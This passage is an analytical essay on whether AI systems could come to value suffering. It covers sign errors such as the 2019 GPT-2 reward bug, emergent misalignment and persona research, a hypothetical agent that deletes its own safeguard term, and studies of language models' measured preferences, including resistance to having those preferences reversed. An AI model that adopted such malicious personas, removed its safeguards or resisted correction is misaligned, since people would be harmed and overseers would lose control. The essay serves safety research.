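Stability is easier to test, at least in principle. We could give copies of a very capable system different final goals, some humane and some cruel, then let them study the same evidence and allow them to revise their goals. If nearly all of them came to oppose suffering, and we had not trained them to, the realist's prediction would be much more plausible. If the cruel ones remained cruel, a realist could still say that they needed more intelligence or more time. The test would therefore be useful only if realists said beforehand how much of each was enough.

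Two forum posts propose a narrower test. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* asks us to imagine that people in the 1800s had aligned a superintelligence with their values, and that it permitted slavery. The post argues that the orthogonality thesis allows values to converge when a goal describes something an agent can investigate. An agent whose goal was justice might discover that slavery was unjust. *Value convergence through rational inquiry* suggests that if this worked, designers could focus on making AI systems rational enough to find out what our value terms refer to. But success with justice would not show that Caligula would reform, because an agent whose goal was suffering would investigate suffering and become better at causing it.

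An AI system's likely goals depend mainly on how people build it. A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* thinks the thesis is obviously true in principle but false in practice, because some combinations of intelligence and goals are much easier to build than others. A proof that a cruel superintelligence could exist would not show how hard it is to build one.

We cannot tell from present AI systems whether intelligence leads to compassion. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morality. If more capable language models did condemn cruelty more reliably, they might have reasoned their way to this view, but they have also learned from a great deal of human writing that condemns cruelty, and developers train them to behave well. To separate these explanations, we would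 have to vary a model's capability while keeping its moral training the same.

A cruel model would not settle the matter either, because a realist could accept that cruelty is compatible with that model's level of intelligence and still expect a more intelligent model to be less cruel. And if developers alone decide when to retrain the model, it has never had a choice like Gandhi's about whether to take the pill, and it may have kept its goal only because it had no chance to change it.

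## Whether such a goal could arise by mistake

Hardly anyone would deliberately build a machine that valued mass suffering, so such a goal would most likely come from an error. Most errors in specifying a goal would not have this result, but a few might, and OpenAI made a small error of this kind in 2019.

### A narrow target

Most possible goals have nothing to do with minds. A powerful system whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone for the atoms in their bodies, but this would leave no one alive to suffer. To maximise suffering, a system would have to keep its victims alive and conscious, and it would need some representation of what harms them. Its goal would have to distinguish suffering from all the other states the same matter could be in.

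In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky calls an AI system a hyperexistential risk if it would produce an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He thinks far fewer utility functions lead to such outcomes than to extinction, because most simple ones imply rearranging the universe in a way that merely kills us.

A goal chosen at random could be very unlikely to favour mass suffering. Suppose a world of mass suffering needs 20 separate features, such as living bodies and working nerves, and a random goal has an even chance of favouring each one. If those chances are independent, the chance that it favours all 20 is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The exact number means little, because the features would not be independent, there is no agreed way to choose a goal at random, and designers don't choose goals that way.

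The argument also covers only a system's goals. A system with a neutral goal could still cause suffering as a side effect, like the agent that used forced labour to make steel. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, points out that a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating animals in agony if the computation were useful. But he expects far less suffering from such side effects than from a system that optimises for suffering.

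### One sign away from human values

Few goals give very high value to abhorrent outcomes, but an attempt to give a system human values could produce one through a small error. Suppose designers write down V, a function that scores every outcome exactly as humans value it. V identifies the worst outcomes as well as the best, so reversing its sign gives −V, an equally coherent function that scores the worst outcomes highest. Yudkowsky imagines a badly designed system in which a cosmic ray reverses the sign by flipping a single bit. The same error in a paperclip maximiser would produce a system that avoided paperclips.

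Tomasik calls a goal that is almost right a near miss. He gives an example from the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked whether an email warning the chairman to change his password was genuine. An IT staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Hackers then got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

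A sign error is especially dangerous for values that oppose something rare. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering it could contain. A system that opposes suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, but if its sign were reversed, it would produce the full amount. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, building the system increases expected suffering. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern about suffering is harmful overall.

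An accurate V could also be dangerous even if the system works correctly. Someone trying to extort the system could threaten to bring about whatever V ranks lowest, since that would be the most effective threat.

Being one sign away from disaster is not always alarming. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that gives −34, and we just try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky thinks trying to prevent errors may be the best we can do about extinction, because anything powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it. But he thinks designers can stay well away from outcomes worse than extinction, because those are a narrow target.

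### The sign error of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real sign error. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations of each passage. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to predict how much people would like a text, and used its score, r, as a reward.

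A model trained on r alone can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here π is the probability that the new model assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/ρ) over texts the new model generates.

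Someone reorganising the code introduced an error that reversed the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty. Their brief account most naturally means that the penalty was reversed twice, once with the whole reward and once on its own, so it still worked as intended. The following made-up scores show why this mattered.

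| What the model writes | r | Penalty | Intended: r − penalty | Everything reversed: −r + penalty | Only r reversed: −r − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly text | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Offensive text | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |

Reversing only r makes fluent offensive text the best choice, but reversing everything makes gibberish the best choice, because the model is then rewarded for moving away from ordinary language.

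The labellers were told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, and this determined what the model learned to write. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only once training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line, could have allowed any labeller to halt the training.

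OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "maximally bad output". The output was bad by the labellers' standard for short pieces of text, but far less bad than the worst outcomes in the world. The case also does not show that GPT‑2 had an abhorrent goal, since a reward used in training need not become the trained system's goal. But it supports Yudkowsky's point on a small scale, because the instruction to labellers about what to avoid also determined what the reversed training would produce.

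### Whether the error could happen in a powerful system

In a 2020 online discussion, people disagreed about whether a similar bug could cause a catastrophe in a much more advanced system. One participant had not settled on a probability beforehand, but guessed that it would have been about one in 3,000 and said that a counterargument had lowered it about tenfold.

A more sceptical participant put the chance at under one in a million, but only for the case in which a system starts out knowing nothing about the world, developers mistakenly train it on the negative of their intended objective, and it kills everyone before they notice. This participant had made the same mistake many times, and the system usually failed to learn at all. If it did learn to do the wrong thing, the participant argued, people would turn it off, as OpenAI did. It could not hide the problem, because the error would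 be obvious long before the system had time to learn to deceive. Only a general distrust of extremely small probabilities kept the participant from giving a lower estimate.

The estimate excluded a system that already knew a great deal and then received its goal as code, which it interpreted literally. The participant agreed that a sign error could be dangerous in such a system, but doubted that anyone would build AI this way. If someone did, the sign would be only one of many things they could get wrong. Another participant added that a reversed goal leads to the worst outcome only if everything else about the system, including its description of human values, is nearly perfect.

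Others were less reassured, because the bug had already happened once, at a major AI company. They argued that careful organisations with automated tests still have disasters, because sooner or later every safeguard fails at the same time, and that developers will keep training runs going overnight because computing power is expensive. Someone also pointed out that the mistake is easy to make. A loss function, which training minimises, and a utility function, which an agent maximises, both return a single number, so a program will run with either one in place of the other.

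Modern language models don't quite fit either case. Like GPT-2, they learn a great deal about the world before anyone trains them with a reward, but developers don't usually give them a complete goal in code to interpret literally, so the low estimate doesn't apply directly to them. That estimate was also of the chance that everyone would die, not that the system would create mass suffering, so we cannot compare it with Tomasik's threshold of one in a million.

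### Giving a reversed agent something harmless to pursue

One proposed safeguard is to give the agent a decoy by adding a term W to its utility function V. Under the new function, U = V + W, the worst possible outcome is some harmless event. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is the appearance of a piece of paper with a particular long code that nobody would otherwise write.

We can compare a universe filled only with these pieces of paper (N) to the flourishing world (F), the empty world (E) and the world of mass suffering (S).

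| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| N | 0 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

An agent with utility function U prefers F, as it should. If the sign of U is reversed, the agent prefers N and covers the universe with paper. Everyone still dies, but nobody is tortured. The decoy would also protect against extortion, since the most effective threat would be to print the code.

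For this to work, W must depend on the number of pieces of paper. If one piece were as bad as a trillion, the reversed agent would print one piece and use its remaining resources to cause suffering. Each kilogram of matter must therefore be worth more to the reversed agent as paper than as part of a suffering creature.

The more serious problem is that an agent with utility function U would want to remove W. Nobody would ever fill the universe with this paper unless W had singled it out, so the agent can make N much less likely by designing a successor without W. Suppose the chance of a sign error is one in a million and the agent otherwise achieves F. If it keeps W, its expected utility is

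0.999999 × 100 + 0.000001 × (−1,000,000) ≈ 99.

If the agent deletes W, a sign error leads to S instead, which U scores at −1,000, so deleting W has an expected utility of about 99.999. The agent deletes W, and a sign error in its successor would again lead to mass suffering. An agent usually protects its goal because changing it would lead to outcomes it likes less, but here the agent expects a lower score from keeping its goal.

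Yudkowsky considers a patch in which W singles out something that we don't care about but that would happen at least once unless the agent prevented it, such as a hailstone of an exact weight. The agent would then have a reason to keep W, because a successor without it would not prevent the event. The event would have to be easy to prevent, because otherwise the agent would neglect V to prevent it.

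Even this might not be enough if the total harm grows in proportion to the number of times the event happens. Suppose the event would naturally happen once, but a reversed agent could make it happen a trillion times. With a one-in-a-million chance of reversal, keeping W leads to a million expected events, compared with about one if the agent deletes W, so the agent would still delete it.

### Leaving out fates worse than death

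Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early system a complete description of human values, especially not the parts that identify what we dislike more than death. The system he has in mind carries out limited tasks and avoids affecting the world in ways its operators haven't approved. If people trained it with labelled examples, they could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad".

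Suppose such a system scores flourishing at 1 and both death and torture at 0. If the sign of its utility function were reversed, it would try to prevent flourishing but would not prefer torture to death. It could still torture people, but it would be unlikely to cause mass suffering without aiming for it, because only a small share of possible outcomes involves mass suffering.

Tomasik mentions a similar option, a utility function that counts happiness and ignores suffering. It gives its lowest value to a world without happiness, so a reversed agent would be satisfied with an empty universe. But an agent that worked properly would accept any amount of suffering to create slightly more happiness.

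A reader of Yudkowsky's article objected that a system that gives torture and death the same value cannot choose death over torture. It would rank human extinction and a world of endless torment equally. It could also make the wrong choice in a hospital. Suppose a dying patient in terrible pain begs for death, and further treatment has a 1% chance of restoring her health and otherwise prolongs the agony. The system scores death at 0 and the treatment at 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, so it keeps her alive.

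How much this matters depends on how often a system would face such choices and whether it could leave them to people. A designer might accept a few terrible decisions in return for making the very worst outcome less likely. But this is a real drawback, and it occurs in a system that is working exactly as intended.

Another reader doubted that a system could learn what we value without learning what we disvalue. To learn whether people value being free from pain, it has to compare that with being in pain. Arbital recommends against making early systems infer human values in general, because anything that identifies V also identifies its minimum. This advice is hard to apply to a language model, because it is trained on many descriptions of cruelty before anyone starts to shape its behaviour. However, a model can learn what cruelty is without having it as a goal.

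### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors found that this knowledge can affect a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

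Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers instead of showing it examples. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, but the model still became broadly misaligned. They took this as a sign that the training drew on something already present in the model.

To find out what it was, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts called features. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the internal activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed the bad behaviour.

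The narrow-target argument is weaker for language models. Malicious goals may be a tiny fraction of all possible goals, but a model trained on many stories about villains already represents malice, and a little more training can make that representation more active. *Where is the Mind* (2026) argues that training on insecure code could not plausibly create malicious responses about medicine, politics and dinner invitations from nothing, so it must draw on patterns the model already had.

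In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these patterns by studying four models whose internal workings are publicly available. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model malicious, but training on questions and answers that an AI system wrote from the same material did.

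The effect may be less robust than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed it almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast recovery at first, but traced much of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers removed those differences, they could again misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### A goal or an adopted character

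When a language model produces text saying it wants to harm people, it might have acquired that goal, or it might be playing a character who has it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend the second explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. If the examples show the assistant secretly putting security flaws in code, the character is more likely to be malicious than competent and honest, so the model starts to portray a malicious one.

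This explains why training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Supplying it is then evidence of helpfulness. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

It also explains cases where the training examples contain nothing harmful. In mid-2026, Qureshi interviewed the AI researcher Owain Evans about a model that had learned innocuous preferences, such as a favourite soup and composer, that matched Adolf Hitler's. The model began to identify as Hitler. Narrow training can also produce good characters. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models that took on a distinctive ethical outlook after training on a narrow set of examples.

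A model with a reversed copy of human values would probably behave differently from these models. If training had turned V into −V, we would expect much the same pattern of malice whatever data caused the reversal. Wang and colleagues instead found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Models trained on obviously bad advice often gave absurd or satirical answers, which seem poorly suited to maximising suffering.

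But a single villainous character doesn't explain all the results either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others that behaved harmfully identified as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart.

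A character can have goals, and a model that portrays a sadist while controlling real equipment could do what a sadist would do. The difference between a goal and a character might not matter much to anyone it harmed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that a powerful AI system with a sadistic or spiteful character could cause outcomes much worse than the loss of everything valuable. The center admits that its approach may not apply to future systems, whose characters could be quite unlike human ones.

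The difference matters for prediction. A character can change with the conversation, and a few new training examples might replace it, whereas an agent with a stable final goal would try to prevent such a change. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a language model has aims of its own apart from the character it portrays. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's article argued that training models to act and see the results gives them a more stable identity, so the distinction may become less clear.

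Emergent misalignment shows that developers can make a model malicious without intending to, but it doesn't show that the model gives suffering a very high value. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment mainly by grading answers to 44 questions. A model can recommend a bank robbery without giving up anything to bring one about, so such answers don't show how highly it values suffering.

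## What the measured preferences of language models show

Researchers can study what a language model values by making it choose between outcomes and fitting a utility function to its choices. They have done this in several ways since 2025, and the results are evidence about whether current models have utility functions at all and, if so, whether those functions rank abhorrent outcomes highly.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

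For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes. In some, the model receives a kayak or spends an hour writing an essay on Hume's *Treatise*. In others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with a single letter. They report testing 18 models with publicly available weights and five proprietary ones, though their appendix lists 33 models.

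A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, so the researchers usually asked it ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes. If a model picks an outcome nine times out of ten when it is option A and seven times out of ten when it is option B, the estimated probability of choosing it is 80%. Some models answer "A" whenever they have no clear preference, and averaging over both orders then gives each outcome a probability of 50%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as expressing indifference. It could equally express a lack of any preference, as in the agent that cannot rank great art against great science. To tell these apart, we would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then chose it consistently.

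An ordinary utility function can't describe choices that vary from one try to the next. The researchers therefore used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome x fluctuates around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve, and on each try the outcome with the higher utility wins. This gives

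P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers used an algorithm that concentrated on pairs with similar scores that it had rarely compared.

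The largest models had circular preferences over less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the quarter expected from a model choosing at random. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues call such preferences coherent, but they mean only that the preferences are complete and transitive, which is weaker than satisfying all four axioms.

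The distances between a model's fitted utilities show how consistently it chooses, not how much it thinks is at stake. If a model always saves ten people rather than nine, and ten rather than none, both probabilities are close to 100%, so the choices don't reveal that the gap between ten and none is larger. To learn whether a model gives an outcome a very high value, we have to give it choices that involve risk.

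*Utility Engineering* tests whether a model's utility for a lottery matches the expected utility of its prizes. The researchers treated each lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, as one more outcome and fitted a utility to it from the model's choices. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of −1, this lottery should have a utility of 0, so a fitted value of 0.4 would be an error of 0.4. The average error was smaller in larger models, including when models had to work out the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the expected utility over the individual candidates.

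Simple predictors trained on a model's internal activity could also estimate its fitted utilities, and were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the activity contains enough information to predict the choices, but not that the model uses anything like a utility when it chooses. Outside the forced choices, when the researchers asked open questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

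### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely quoted results concern how models trade one group's lives against another's. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number N of some good X, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

"Utility Engineering" also estimates how much of one good has the same utility to a model as a given amount of another. GPT-4o would trade about ten lives from the United States for one from Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny that it prefers people from one country to people from another.

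To see how a ten-to-one rate arises, suppose N American lives have a utility of 0.5 ln(N) and N Japanese lives have a utility of 0.5 ln(N) + 1.15. (These coefficients are invented to match the reported rate.) One Japanese life then has a utility of 1.15, since ln(1) = 0. N American lives have the same utility when 0.5 ln(N) = 1.15, so ln(N) = 2.3 and N is about 10.

If the two variances add up to 1, a gap of 1.15 means that the model chooses one Japanese life over one American life about 87% of the time, which is a less extreme preference than an exchange rate of 10 to 1 suggests. The rate is that high because utility rises slowly with the number of lives. With a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.5 for both countries, the same gap would produce a rate of about 100 to 1, because it would take many more American lives to make up the difference. An extreme exchange rate can therefore mean that a model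 strongly favours one group or that its preferences depend little on the number of lives.

The rate may also depend on the number of lives. If the slope for Japanese lives were 0.6 and the American slope stayed at 0.5, one Japanese life would still be worth ten American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would be worth about 2,500 American lives, or 25 each.

### Whether one utility function is enough

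Zhou and Ackerman (2026) partly replicated these results in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which tested seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The models chose between policies, or between saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species. They fitted a separate utility function for each model and type of outcome, then checked it against choices they hadn't used for fitting. The functions predicted 94.4% of these choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%.

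A model can get a high score like this and still make exceptions that matter. Suppose it answers from a humane ranking 95% of the time and from the exact reverse of that ranking 5% of the time. It would choose the humane option most of the time in every pair, so a single humane ranking would predict every majority choice, and the other answers would look like noise.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) investigated whether such inconsistencies are noise. They asked seven models with publicly available weights to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

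Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this condition more than random sampling could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

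Preferences can break the condition and still fit the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because it lets each outcome have its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The formula gives a probability of 84% for A over B and 60% for B over C, but only 69% for A over C. The means give a single ranking, but the condition fails because C's utility varies so widely. A true cycle, such as the one with the athlete, cannot fit the model. Under the formula, an outcome wins more than half the time only if its mean is higher, and three means cannot each be higher than the next in a circle.

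Chawla and colleagues suggest that models switch between several rankings, each of which is consistent. A model that uses the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B equally often will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Its overall preferences then form a cycle, although no single ranking contains one. In their tests, a fitted mixture of up to five rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the half-lives and the Moral Machine.

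On the Moral Machine, it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, and between two and three to describe those of human participants. Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one, which protected children and pregnant women. A mixture of rankings doesn't always indicate conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among American cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which is surely confusion about Denver. Some apparent conflicts over whom to sacrifice could be confusion too. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

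A model may rank options consistently but give inconsistent estimates of how far apart they are. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked for judgments in dollars about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another. If both rooms cost $150, these estimates imply that the price of the second would have to rise by $60 for the person to find them equally attractive. If the model instead estimates a rise of $30 when asked directly, it has given two different measurements of the same gap.

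All six models failed the overall test of whether one utility function could explain their answers. The two ways of asking gave measurably different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite options in 2% to 13%. The best-fitting utility function's error was only a few per cent of the typical price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

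These answers concern what a described person would pay, so they don't directly measure the model's own values. People's answers to questions about money are also inconsistent. But the result matters for abhorrent outcomes because giving an outcome very high value means valuing it much more than other outcomes. If a model's answers imply a different gap in value when we ask about two outcomes separately than when we ask about them together, there may be no fact about how highly it values either.

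Measured preferences can also change with the circumstances. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer to a moral dilemma in 30% of runs, but in only 14% nine days later with the same prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the context in which a model is deployed changes which countries it prefers. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or placed them after long passages about software.

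Changing the character a model plays can make a much bigger difference. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to the results. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. So one model can produce quite different sets of utilities. If we told it to answer as Caligula, it might well give suffering the highest utility, but even if a utility function fitted those answers well, that would not show that the model itself had Caligula's goal.

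### Preferences and behaviour

Answering "A" or "B" has no consequences for the model or anyone else, so Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would work harder for the outcomes it chose.

The researchers asked the seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each task was part of a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

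Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work. Adding a direct appeal to make an effort produced entries that won 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced entries that won 61.2% of the time.

Motivation may not work this way, since a conscientious human translator may care which charity receives the prize money and still translate equally well for either one. The model might also not believe that the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion allows for both possibilities, because they claim only that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences act as incentives or affect behaviour elsewhere.

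The models did respond to one kind of promise, that winning would fund a harmful cause. Their entries then won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor, and only 29.9% of the time for grant abstracts, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. A model that secretly valued harm should have done better work for these causes. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the result may not extend to harms that look less familiar.

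Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' stated preferences with how the models moved through a virtual environment and which conversation topics they chose. Stated preferences correlated reliably with behaviour, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that the preferences models showed on questionnaires did not consistently predict their choices in games. Three models took 15 tests, ten established and five new, of how someone weighs their own income, other people's income, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflict, such as sharing a resource that players can exhaust. Preferences estimated from one game helped to predict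 choices in the others, so the models' behaviour seems to follow some pattern that the tests don't measure.

Abels and colleagues separate a model's preferences from mistakes such as failing to plan ahead. They do this by assuming that placing a higher value on an action never makes a model less likely to choose it. This assumption rules out a planner that minimises its own reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be ruled out from behaviour alone. The same assumption is built into the Thurstonian formula.

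Gu, Wang and Han (2025) report in *Alignment Revisited* that small changes to a prompt often reverse a model's choice, and that models depart from principles they have endorsed. Their evidence is weaker than it first appears. In one example, they ask a model whether people prioritise attractiveness over money when choosing a partner, then tell it that it is Peter and must choose between Veronica and Flora. A model could truthfully say what most people do and still choose differently as Peter without contradicting itself.

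*Utility Engineering* also provides some evidence about whether measured preferences would last. Larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, as would an agent that refused Gandhi's pill. But a model that gives low utility to such a future won't necessarily resist it, and the preferences turned out to be easy to change. Training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 questions to imitate a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73% to 91%.

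### The missing zero

The sign of a fitted utility does not by itself show whether a model approves or disapproves of an outcome. The Thurstonian formula uses only differences between means, so adding 5 to every mean changes none of its predictions. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

When a model is forced to choose between outcomes, one of them will rank highest even if all of them are terrible. Suppose a humane model compares the torture of 10, 100 and 1,000 people, and prefers fewer victims every time. If we set the average utility to zero, the torture of ten people will have a positive utility, but only because the other outcomes on the list are worse.

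The exchange-rate curves cannot supply the missing zero. As N approaches 0, ln(N) falls without limit, so a rising curve assigns a utility of minus infinity to saving nobody. A finite utility for that outcome would have to come from a separate question.

One remedy is to add an outcome in which everything stays as it is, and set its utility to zero. An event then has positive utility if the model would rather it happened than not. But the sign still depends on which outcome we set to zero. A world could be better than the present one but worse than an empty one. Its utility would be positive if the present world were at zero and negative if the empty world were.

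*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of whether language models have anything like pleasure or pain, describes a study by Ren and colleagues that did estimate an absolute zero, the point separating positive experiences from negative ones. They asked models about their own experiences, such as being berated by a user. Across 42 models, the correlation between what models reported about these experiences and how they compared them afterwards averaged 0.47. Even if this zero is correct, it applies only to a model's own experiences, so a model could find a conversation about torture unpleasant and still prefer that the torture continue.

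We can detect a preference for more suffering without a zero point on the utility scale. If two worlds differ only in how much suffering they contain, adding a constant to every utility doesn't change which one is preferred.

### Unequal weights and a taste for suffering

GPT-4o's exchange rates are disturbing, but they don't show that it ranks anyone's death above their survival. The table compares three possible weights for saving an American patient, on a scale where saving a Japanese patient counts for 1 and saving nobody counts for 0.

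| Weight on an American patient | Save 1 Japanese patient | Save 10 American patients | Save all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The reported rate corresponds to the middle row. A model with these weights discriminates against Americans, but it would save all 11 patients if it could. Only a model with the weights in the last row would rather let the ten Americans die even if it could save everyone.

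The abstract of *Utility Engineering* makes a stronger claim, that some AI systems are "anti-aligned with specific individuals". If this means that a model's utility falls as a particular person's wellbeing rises, it is a form of spite towards that person and not just a low weight on their wellbeing. A ratio between two positive weights cannot establish such spite. Spite towards specific people would also be very different from giving a high value to the suffering of people in general.

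However, Mazeika and colleagues also scored their outcomes by how much power each would give an AI system. They found that larger models tended to give low utilities to power that relied on physical force, though a few capable models did not.

None of these studies set out to look for a taste for suffering, and most could easily miss one.

| Study | What models choose between | How a taste for suffering might appear |
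|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, main list | Varied events, including disasters | Disasters would rank high, but they involve much besides suffering |
| Mazeika and colleagues, exchange rates | Amounts of wellbeing for particular people or AI systems | Utility would fall as wellbeing rose |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Lives saved, or policies | Possibly not at all, since a sadist may want its victims alive |
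| Chawla and colleagues | Which of two people to sacrifice | Not at all, since someone dies either way |
| Abels and colleagues | Money and effects on the environment | Suffering is not among the outcomes, and the fitted weight on the environment cannot be negative |

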